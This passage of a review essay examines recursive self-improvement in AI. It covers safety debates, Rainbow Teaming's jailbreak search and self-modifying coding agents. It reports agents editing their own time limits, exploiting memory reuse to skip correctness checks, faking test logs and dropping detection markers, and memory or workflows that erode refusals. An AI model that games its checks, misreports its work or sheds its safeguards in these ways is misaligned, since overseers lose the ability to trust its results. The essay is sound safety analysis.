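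The same is true of their "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. The example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while its registry of add-on skills grew to over 5,400 and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This one project evidently grew faster than its security, but better engineering might have improved all three. The trade-off is strict only for a system that can't be improved on all three at once. When Sims let his creatures settle before scoring them, he removed an exploit and also got more interesting movement.

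Sheth and colleagues propose safeguards that would change along with the system. Lightweight automatic monitors would screen every artifact and send suspicious ones to more capable reviewers. Benchmarks would adapt as the system gained abilities, and testers would probe the whole process instead of one finished model. A budget could also limit how much more complex each artifact is than the last. Sheth and colleagues tested none of these ideas. A budget would slow the growth in complexity but not cap the total. If complexity can rise by 5 percent per step, it can grow more than elevenfold in 50 steps. They also suggest open-ended overseers, but by their own argument nobody could fully predict what those overseers would do.

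Sheth and colleagues also reply to opponents who hope that groups of agents will learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. They answer that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in an open-ended one. Tierra's social organisms are a good example, because cheaters could live off them. The paper is less clear about what developers should do. Sheth and colleagues write that the risks must be addressed "before further development", but in answering critics they deny that they want development broadly constrained.

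### Clune's case for going ahead

Clune explained in 2026 why he had co-founded a company to build self-improving AI despite his own warnings. He gave three reasons: the technology's benefits, its inevitability, and the chance to use open-ended search to make AI safer. He also wrote that he had lost sleep over the question for years and deeply empathized with people who worry about safety.

He hopes superintelligence will cure all diseases, provide abundance without further damage to ecosystems, and give everyone a nearly free personal education. He believes these gains will outweigh the harms, but he does not estimate either.

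Even if he is right, his argument compares superintelligence with no superintelligence, while the practical choice is often between building it sooner and building it more carefully. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of a world population of 8 billion. Even on the generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the delay made nothing safer, it would only lead to more deaths. The case for speed therefore depends on what people could learn in the extra time, which the essay does not discuss.

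In 2019, Clune wrote that he struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after becoming able to, and concluded that if self-improving AI was inevitable, people should prepare for it. He now says he believes it is inevitable. Human reproductive cloning may be a counterexample to his 2019 observation, since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. But cloning people promises little profit, whereas Recursive raised $650 million before publishing any results.

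Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its arrival date is not fixed. If it arrives in ten years instead of five, safety researchers get five more years to work, and another well-funded company joining the effort may bring the date forward. Every developer can argue that the technology is inevitable, and each one who builds it for that reason makes the prediction more likely to come true. Some people in the industry also seem to think a slower pace is possible. According to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, several AI industry leaders joined a call in September to slow the technology down.

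The best version of Clune's argument is that careful people should take part if others will build the technology anyway. Whether this helps depends on how much safer they make it and how much they speed it up. The essay commits Recursive to putting safety first and expanding its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful, but it gives no condition under which the company would stop.

### Open-ended search as a safety tool

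Clune's third reason is the easiest to test because he cites three published methods that he or others at Recursive worked on. He says the methods find surprising abilities and failures in leading AI models and can help developers fix them automatically.

In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues used a MAP-Elites search to find many different prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The team included Tim Rocktäschel, now another of Recursive's founders. Each run ended with 100 prompts after 2,000 rounds of search. About 92 percent of them worked against two small models from Meta's Llama family, and 98 percent against two other small models. An AI judge decided which answers were unsafe. It agreed with people 81 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 83 percent of the time.

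The researchers then repeated the search 15 times against one of the Llama models. They used the prompts from 12 of these searches to train the model to refuse and kept the 300 prompts from the remaining three for testing. The share of test prompts that worked fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent, with little change in the model's scores on general tests. But when the researchers ran a new search against the retrained model, 39 percent of the resulting prompts worked.

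The gap between 0.3 and 39 percent is the most useful result for the safety dispute. The 300 test prompts came from searches against the old model, so they mostly measured whether the training had fixed the kinds of weakness already found, while the new search could adapt to the retrained model. A developer who had stopped at 0.3 percent would have underestimated the remaining weakness by a factor of more than 100. The training still brought the figure down from 92 to 39 percent, and the researchers expect further rounds to reduce it more. But attackers can run such searches too, and prompts found by targeting one model were, on average, about half as successful against others.

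Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, searched for abilities and failures of any kind. One language model, the scientist, is given some earlier tasks, generates a new one, writes the code to score it, and discards it if it is too similar to the closest tasks in the archive. A second model, the subject, then attempts the task. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. Its 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 sufficiently new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents per task. The subject solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence.

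Human reviewers judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed well with human judgments, with an F1 score of 0.86 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, and the automatic judge marked somewhat too many answers as correct. This is a drawback for safety testing because the most worrying new abilities are likely to involve difficult tasks.

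The search was also far from complete, since about a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new after 5,000 rounds. When Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from Anthropic, replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, many of them more unusual. A developer therefore cannot conclude that a model lacks an ability just because one scientist model did not find it. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement existing safety tests, not to replace them.

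The third method pits strategies against one another. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) have language models write and improve the strategies' code. One version refines the strategies through competition, one searches only for novelty, and the one they consider most promising searches for strategies that are both good and varied. They tried these versions on a pursuit game and on Gandalf, a simulation in which an attacker tries to break through a language model's defenses. Dharna and colleagues call Gandalf simple, so results on it can show that the approach is workable but reveal little about protecting a leading model.

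The three projects support Clune's claim that open-ended search can find weaknesses people might miss. They support his larger argument less well, because their targets were fixed models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Protecting a self-improving AI would require a search that keeps up as the system changes itself, and none of the three tested that. Sheth and colleagues accept the benefits of such tools but say that open-ended systems themselves still need safety analysis.

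### Keeping people in the research loop

In December 2025, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, both at Meta, proposed a different goal in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. Foerster had worked with Clune on The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from the first idea to the finished paper. Weston and Foerster (2025) argued that developers should instead build AI that is good at doing research with people, which they call co-improvement. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyze failures together, and each would learn from the other.

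Weston and Foerster argue that people working with AI can reach superintelligence faster and more safely than AI improving itself autonomously. They think collaboration is faster because people and AI are still good at different things. Past breakthroughs, such as the image-recognition networks of 2012, took human researchers many smaller advances and wrong turns, and a good AI partner could shorten that process. They think it is safer because people who take part in every step have more chances to notice a problem and change direction. A fully autonomous system could pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" without regard to human needs.

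Neither half of the argument is backed by an experiment, and the case for speed has since weakened. The TasteVal results suggest that people may now have less to contribute to planning experiments than to choosing research problems. But as AI improves, a company that insists on human participation may fall behind one that does not.

The safety argument holds up better, although it depends on what the people involved do. Someone who approves hundreds of changes a day without understanding them has little control. Weston and Foerster want developers to create benchmarks and training data for research collaboration, much as they did for coding, and the benchmarks could also measure whether the human partners understand the work. Their proposal is a different route to superintelligence, and they expect it to produce a system that can improve itself, built with people involved at each step.

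### Calls to stop

Other critics want companies to abandon autonomous self-improvement. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that it was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". His main reason is that AI works much faster than people, so each task it takes over speeds up the next round of improvement and leaves people less time to check the results.

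The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) appeared on November 18 and publicized a statement against Anthropic's activities. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and several Nobel laureates. Aguirre argued that people would lose the ability to monitor, understand or control AI systems that build their own successors, and that this would threaten billions of lives. He called on Anthropic to stop immediately and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. Such a law would also answer Clune's argument from inevitability, since it would bind every company it covered.

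The institute's evidence for acceleration is fairly strong. It cites METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic and a disclosure in the company's filing to go public that Claude writes more than 90 percent of its own code. The evidence for a loss of control is weaker. The institute writes that "experts agree" on the danger but cites no survey. It does quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and the company's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. These warnings carry some weight because they come from people with an interest in continuing the work, but they are personal judgments.

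A ban on recursive self-improvement would also have to define it. Some companies count any contribution by AI to the next model, while others mean only a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the first kind has been going on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. Banning it would therefore outlaw ordinary practice across the industry. But a ban limited to full autonomy would not currently affect Anthropic, which says that Claude leads 26 percent of its model research and development under human supervision, Fortune reports. Aguirre worries about that share growing, so a law that satisfied him would have to cap it below 100 percent.

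## Language-model agents that rewrite code and defeat their own tests, from 2024

Companies publish little about how AI changes their own research, so outsiders can check few of the claims for or against a ban. Smaller systems are better documented. Since 2024, Sakana AI, its academic partners and others have published systems in which a language model rewrites programs, sometimes including the program that controls the model. Several of these systems got around their own tests.

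### What changes when a language model writes the mutations

GenProg, which evolved patches for faulty programs, made random edits and used tests to select the useful ones. A language model first reads the program, often with error messages and earlier scores, and then writes a version that is likely to do better. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, call such models "variation-generating engines" and point out that the models' prior knowledge of algorithms makes the search much faster than random search.

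Suppose an improvement needs three particular edits, random mutation makes each one once in a thousand tries, and one or two alone bring no benefit. Selection then can't collect the edits one at a time, and all three occur together only about once in a billion mutations. A language model that has seen similar code may write all three in its first reply, and it can do the same if the edits produce an exploit.

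Developers can also give a language model instructions, such as which code to leave alone. GenProg's random mutations couldn't follow instructions, so its developers could only change the tests or block certain actions. But a language model may also change code in order to raise the score, and the code alone often doesn't reveal whether that was the reason. When a GenProg candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, by contrast, the deletion arose by chance and selection rewarded it.

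### The AI Scientist's time limit

Sakana AI built the AI Scientist with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia, and released it in August 2024. The system starts from a small working codebase on a machine learning topic. A language model proposes ideas, searches the literature to see whether they are new, edits the experiment's code, runs it and writes up the results. Each paper costs about $15.

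In the announcement, Sakana AI described two incidents as "bloopers". In one run, the model added a command that made the experiment script keep launching new copies of itself. In another, an experiment ran past its time limit, and the model edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

Sakana AI wrote that the system had modified "its own execution script", which makes the incidents sound more dramatic than they were. As far as the released code shows, the model broke no rule. Its job was to edit the experiment script, and the time limit appears to have been part of that script. The prompts in the released code don't mention a time limit, but they do contain a confusing passage about the command that starts each experiment, and the model may have taken it as a request to put that command in the script.

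The incidents are still a useful warning, because a program that can edit its own time limit isn't bound by it. In the released version, the limit is in a separate program that the model can't change. Storage was also at risk. In another run, the model changed the code to save a copy of its neural network after every training step, and the copies took up nearly a terabyte.

### The AI CUDA Engineer's speedups

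Sakana AI's next case involved a real flaw in an evaluation. Graphics chips run small programs called kernels, which developers often write in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, includes kernels for common operations. Faster kernels would save computing time and energy, and in February 2025 Sakana AI introduced the AI CUDA Engineer to find them automatically.

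The system first translates a PyTorch operation into a working kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. An evolutionary search then looks for faster versions. The system gives several language models up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and the models write new ones. It tests four proposals at a time and stores the results in an archive, from which it can also draw examples for other tasks.

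Lange and colleagues tested it on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark. They reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 tasks, and a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. A few operations ran more than 50 times faster. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x".

A Twitter user called main_horse tested some of the kernels and helped show that the system had cheated. According to Lange and colleagues, it had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Memory reuse, for example, can make this possible. The checker might compute the correct answer and then release the memory that holds it. If the computer assigns the same memory to the new kernel's output, a kernel that does nothing will appear to return the correct answer very quickly.

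The report says the exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases", while the company's later statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), says "a number of cases". Neither phrase gives a count. The report also describes checking the best kernels for accuracy and exploitative code, so either those checks missed the exploit or the team added them afterward. A few false results could easily produce the largest speedups while hardly changing the median.

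Seven months later, a team led by the same researcher found a bigger problem in the benchmark itself. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded 88 tasks with flaws, such as outputs that barely depended on the input or an unnecessarily slow PyTorch baseline, the average speedup fell to 1.49 times.

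One of the flawed tasks ended with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ into positive fractions that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

The softmax of a single number is always exp(x₁)/exp(x₁) = 1. The task averaged its data down to one number at each position before applying the softmax, so the correct output was 1 for every input. A language model wrote a kernel that always returned 1, with a code comment explaining why. The kernel ran about 124 times faster than PyTorch.

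Another task multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its main diagonal. This only requires multiplying each row by one number, but the PyTorch version did it inefficiently. A kernel that simply scaled each row was 51 times faster.

Both kernels give correct answers, unlike one that evades the correctness check. The diagonal kernel is a sensible improvement, although any competent programmer could have made it in PyTorch without writing a kernel. The February report had named fused 3D convolutions and diagonal matrix multiplication as examples of speedups of at least 50 times, and the September paper uses one of each as its examples of compromised tasks. Some of the most impressive early results were therefore probably due more to flaws in the tasks than to the quality of the kernels.

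Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values. The best speedup on this benchmark was about 2.5 times. Some simple kernels lost performance on input sizes that the search had not used, while a kernel for a larger network kept its advantage.

Other researchers have since adopted their own checks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed kernels from Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 in order to compare them with its own results. For each task, it checked the fastest supposedly correct kernel for gaming and, if it found any, moved on to the next fastest. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that retests each new record with unfamiliar input sizes and extreme values. Of the records it checked, 95.9 percent passed and 1.8 percent failed, even though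 all had already passed the benchmark's own test.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The AI CUDA Engineer improves kernels but not itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of search to the agent's own code. Clune is a senior author, and Sakana AI took part. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible in practice. Nobody can prove, for example, that a coding agent will do better with an extra search tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore tests each change on a benchmark and keeps a growing archive of agents, similar to a population in biological evolution.

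The first agent is a language model controlled by a short Python program. The program gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The search can rewrite this program, including its prompts and tools, but never changes the model. In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications.

A run lasts 80 iterations, and each iteration creates one new agent in five steps:

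1. The search picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score, falls with the number of working children it already has, and never reaches zero.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. The search discards it if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code.
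5. The search adds the remaining children to the archive and tests the promising ones on more tasks.

The rule for choosing parents keeps the search from concentrating on one successful agent. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 40 percent of tasks and has three children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 20 percent and has no children gets 0.20, so the search is twice as likely to pick the weaker agent.

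Testing in stages saves money, since a single run on the SWE-bench benchmark took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, agents fix real problems in open-source Python projects. The researchers used a version in which people had checked that every task was solvable. Agents that could still edit code after the first 10 tasks attempted 50 more. Those that solved over 40 percent of the 60 and ranked among the archive's top two attempted another 140. On the second benchmark, Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages, agents needed to solve over 40 percent of the first 10 tasks to go on to a set of 50.

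The method assumes that as an agent gets better at coding, it also gets better at improving itself, because modifying its own program is a coding task. The researchers did not let agents change the search process, which chooses parents and maintains the archive.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The best agent scored 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, up from 20.0 percent, which was about level with the best open-source agent the benchmark's organizers had verified at the time. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing specific pieces of text, so they no longer had to overwrite whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one.

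Two control experiments tested which parts of the method mattered. In the first, the original agent wrote every modification, so later agents could improve at the benchmark but not at producing their successors. This version improved early and then leveled off. The second had no archive and always modified the latest version that could still edit code, so a bad change made further progress harder. The complete system did better than both controls on both benchmarks. A search that kept only the current best agent would have discarded the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors from iterations 4 and 56, which scored worse than their parents.

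Part of the gain on Polyglot was luck. The score rose 24 points, from 14.0 to 38.0 percent, on the 50 tasks used during the search. It rose only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, although the starting agent had scored about the same on both. A score of 38 percent on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of many agents is likely to have been lucky on the tasks used to select it, an effect called regressional Goodhart that requires no cheating.

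Most of the improvement was real, because it carried over to situations that the search had not rewarded, which an exploit of one benchmark's peculiarities would not usually do. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, where the score rose from 20.0 to 24.5 percent. When the researchers replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the original agent solved 19.0 percent.

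Replacing the language model has since been enough to beat the DGM's best score, and the DGM's successors match or exceed that score on the same benchmarks with less computing or fewer fixed parts.

### Logs of tests that never ran

Sakana AI's blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes two failures involving an agent's record of its tool use. In the first, agents claimed to have run tests they had not run. A coding agent normally sends a command to a tool and receives the result. When the record of earlier commands and results had grown very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote both the command and an invented result as ordinary text instead.

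In the example that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the agent was working on Django, a framework for building websites. Without running any tests, it wrote a log showing six tests passing in 0.001 seconds and explained why that speed was to be expected. The false log became part of the text the model worked from, so the agent continued as though its changes had passed.

Sakana AI describes this as the DGM hacking its reward function, but that description doesn't fit well. The benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code, so a fake log can't raise an agent's score. It is more likely to lower the score, because an agent stops looking for mistakes once the log appears to show that its code works. Zhang and colleagues call the behavior hallucination, which is more accurate. Selection should have worked against it, but the behavior came from the language model, and the search could only change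 the program around the model.

### A perfect score from missing markers

The researchers then asked the DGM to solve the problem of hallucinated tool use. They had the agents' program add special markers to its log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point for a log without hallucinated tool use and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

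Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, because agents that could see it gamed the score more often. They also told the agents not to change the markers. The search ran for 150 iterations, and two of its agents stood out.

Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Full marks on two tasks and one point on the third would produce this average. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use to detect hallucinations. The search then produced various remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text if no tool had run. The researchers judged this a genuine but partial solution. Deleting a false result keeps the agent from relying on it, but the model still generates it. The deletion may also remove the evidence the checker looks for, so this fix and a cover-up could get the same score.

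Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers and recorded tool use in a different format. The model continued to hallucinate tool calls, but it had no markers to copy into them, so the checker did not detect them.

It is unclear whether the model intended to cheat. Removing the markers broke an explicit instruction and produced a perfect score, which looks suspicious. But the model couldn't see the checking code, and comments in the new code describe the change as a switch to a more structured format, which programmers often make when tidying code. Even if the change was an innocent mistake, selection would have favored it, as it favored Ofria's organisms.

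The experiment doesn't establish how often this happens. It used only three tasks per agent. Sakana AI writes that the DGM produced real solutions "in many instances" and removed the markers "in some cases", and the paper examines one example of each in detail. Hiding the checker and forbidding the exploit were not enough to prevent it. The researchers caught it by reading the agent's recorded code changes.

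### Choosing parents by their descendants

Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia found that an agent's own score is often a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve, contrary to the assumption behind the DGM that good coders make good parents. Their 2025 Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates what they call clade metaproductivity, which combines the benchmark results of an agent and all its descendants, together known as a clade.

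For example, suppose one agent solves 40 percent of tasks and its two children solve 20 and 25 percent, while another agent solves 30 percent and its two children solve 45 and 50 percent. The DGM's rule would slightly favor the first agent because it has the higher score and the same number of children, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor the second.

The researchers also proved a link to Schmidhuber's original idea, the Gödel machine. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarizes the result, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine under reasonable assumptions. In practice, the system can only estimate that value from the few descendants it has, because the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet.

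The estimates were good enough to help the Huxley-Gödel Machine do better than earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot. The news site The Decoder reports that the machine matched or beat agents designed by people while using much less computing power.

The new measure does not protect against exploits, because it still consists of benchmark scores. It could even favor exploits that an agent's descendants inherit over those they soon lose. If all of an agent's descendants inherited a loophole it had found, their high scores would count in its favor, and the search would create more of its descendants.

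### Agents that edit how they improve

In the DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's failures into instructions for its next change, and the agents couldn't modify it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. Clune and Foerster also worked on the project, much of which took place at Meta.

A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The meta agent can therefore change how it makes future changes. This matters most outside coding, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry, to use the researchers' example, doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

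On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the DGM, although nobody had designed it for coding. Its median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent over five runs. The two systems differed much more at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. The unmodified DGM had a median score of zero, a version that people adapted to the task reached 59 percent, and the hyperagents reached 71 percent. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The starting agent had also scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right format.

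In another task, similar to the work of Sims and Krcah, the agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, they wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The adapted DGM often wrote rewards that only taught the robot to stand tall, while the hyperagents' rewards almost always taught it to jump.

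To test whether the agents had learned to improve, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They stopped each meta agent from changing itself and let it create up to 50 new task agents. The original meta agent had a median gain of zero. Meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards had a median gain of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all of this gain came from the meta agent. When the researchers transferred it alone, the gain was 0.62, and when they transferred only the task agent, it was 0.10.

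The evolved meta agents had written themselves tools for tracking scores and keeping notes. One note records that an earlier change had overcorrected, so that the agent now accepted 94 percent of papers, and lists rules to try next. Such notes help an agent avoid repeating mistakes, but they also show it in detail what raises its score, which would be equally useful for gaming that score.

The researchers kept the final test tasks away from the agents, but they acknowledge that this "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy". An agent can still exploit the tasks that decide whether it becomes a parent. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change how the search chose parents or scored agents, which the researchers say made the experiments more stable and safer. They also present first results from letting the system improve how it chooses parents. They see letting it change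 the evaluation as a possible next step, though an agent with that ability could create its own loopholes.

### How the new exploits compare with GenProg's

Many of these exploits have close counterparts among GenProg's.

| Weak point | GenProg | Language-model systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Programs slept, which used no processor time | The AI Scientist edited the limit |
| Evidence used for scoring | A program deleted the stored answers | A DGM agent stopped writing the markers |
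| Test that a trivial program can pass | An empty list counted as sorted | A kernel returned a constant |
| Fault in the testing software | A program that always crashed passed | Kernels avoided the correctness check |

The weak points are the same because they lie in the tests rather than the search method. A score cannot be trusted if a candidate can alter the evidence for it, whether random edits or a language model produced that candidate. The damage can spread differently, though. Deleting the answer files affected every GenProg candidate at once, whereas the DGM agent changed only its own code, so the false score could spread only to its descendants.

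Language models also leave more for a reader to examine than GenProg, whose edits came without reasons. The constant kernel, for example, included a comment that explained the trick. But a plausible comment can make a harmful change look routine, as the comment about structured formats did.

Loopholes remain common in the benchmarks that drive such searches. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16 percent, given only the task description. If an agent honestly solved 20 percent of tasks, and loopholes were equally common in the tasks it could and couldn't solve, learning to exploit every loophole would raise its score to about 33 percent without any improvement in its programming.

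*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how often agents that used visible tests to improve code raised their scores on those tests but not on hidden tasks. This happened in 73.8 percent of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8 percent of those on ALE-Bench, which involves designing algorithms. This definition of reward hacking is broad because it also includes honest changes that happen to work only on the visible tests, such as a kernel tuned to one input size.

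The share of cases that met the definition rose from 26.4 percent after 10 rounds of improvement to 57.8 percent after 100. Having agents criticize their own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in the score, reduced the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and made the problem worse in some settings.

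## Loss of safe behavior as agents change themselves, from 2025

A self-improving agent can also lose good behavior it started with, even if nobody attacks it. For example, a customer-service agent might keep notes on past conversations and the ratings they earned. Customers who get refunds tend to give high ratings, so the agent begins to offer refunds to people who haven't asked. Its notes are all accurate, but the rule it drew from them costs its employer money.

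Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use this example and call the general problem misevolution, meaning self-improvement in an unintended direction with undesirable or harmful results. Like the evolution of Ofria's organisms, misevolution needs no intent, because an update that helps with tasks can stay even if it makes the agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, add that saved information that is harmless at first may become unsafe when the agent reuses it more widely, or gives it more authority, than the original situation justified.

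### Four routes to misevolution

Shao and colleagues tested four parts of an agent that can change: the language model, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, which is the sequence of steps that produces an answer.

The researchers compared models before and after self-training. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model trained on self-generated data did worse on safety tests. When the researchers ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. An agent that operates a computer also stopped avoiding phishing sites after self-training, and it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused. However, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that ordinary training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so the decline may have little to do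 with the model choosing its own tasks.

The memory experiment produced the best-known figure. A coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and saved summaries of useful strategies. The model itself did not change. Shao and colleagues then asked the agent for harmful software. It refused 99.4 percent of requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4 percent with them. This is a fall of 45 percentage points, though they report it as a 45 percent reduction. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. With the strategies, about a quarter of requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful result.

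This comparison cannot separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of adding any long text about coding to the prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

In a simulation of the refund example, the agent's behavior stayed stable for about 50 conversations. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and became much less safe by round 60. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports an early decline in safety, among agents doing simulated household tasks. The agents' memories came only from harmless tasks, but harmful requests soon succeeded more often, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety.

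Shao and colleagues tested how agents reuse their own tools, using 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive file, and then reuse it where a security flaw would matter. On average across eight models, 65.5 percent of cases were unsafe. The paper's introduction says over 76 percent, which matches only the worst model. Neither number measures a decline in safety, because the agents may have written equally insecure code before they began saving tools.

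Agents were even worse at rejecting tools from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. The best model refused 7.3 percent of them, and 69 percent when the prompt told it to check for safety. This test involves an attacker, so it does not test the simplest form of misevolution.

An automatic search selected the workflow, or sequence of steps, that did best on programming problems. This workflow generated three answers independently and had the model choose among them. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the share that succeeded rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

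Simple arithmetic may explain most of the fall in refusals. If each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, and the workflow chooses a refusal only when it has no alternative, the new refusal rate is

0.363³ ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 percent. Answers to the same request are not truly independent, so the close match with 5.6 percent may be partly luck. But a workflow can evidently become less safe just by giving the same model more chances to comply.

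Das and colleagues used a stricter comparison to show that an agent's updates cause such failures. They built 48 sequences of tasks for a simulated personal assistant and paired each evolving agent with one that could not save changes. After a series of ordinary requests, they froze the evolving agent and gave both agents the same safety tests. They counted a failure only if the unchanging agent stayed safe and an AI judge traced the problem to an earlier update. Such failures occurred with all three models and all three kinds of update. Because the researchers had repeatedly revised the tasks to find failures, the results do not show how often they would happen in normal use.

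### Why a known failure can keep running

An unsafe update can remain in a program even after it is found. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the Darwin Gödel Machine team, studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* using small programs that must check permission before acting. Each history begins with a correct program, called the founder, which a fixed language model then rewrites repeatedly, often to make it run more efficiently. The test environment independently records unauthorized actions, and a program also fails if it refuses permitted work.

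A program can save money by storing the result of a permission check and repeating the check only when the version number of the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed all the original tests. After four generations, the researchers introduced a new way to revoke permission that did not change the version number. Of the 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 then acted without permission. The founder program, which checked permission every time, remained correct.

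Three further comparisons each changed one decision and kept the rest of the situation the same.

| Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of stored programs | Whether old scores or current tests decide which program runs | 22 of 48 histories unsafe with old scores, none with current tests |
| Failed program, proposed repairs and test results | What runs if every repair fails | Keeping the failed program restored safety in 0 of 14 cases, returning to the founder in all 14 |
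| 42 failed programs, tests and feedback | Which program the language model edits | 14 still unsafe after six generations of editing the failed program, 1 after editing the founder |

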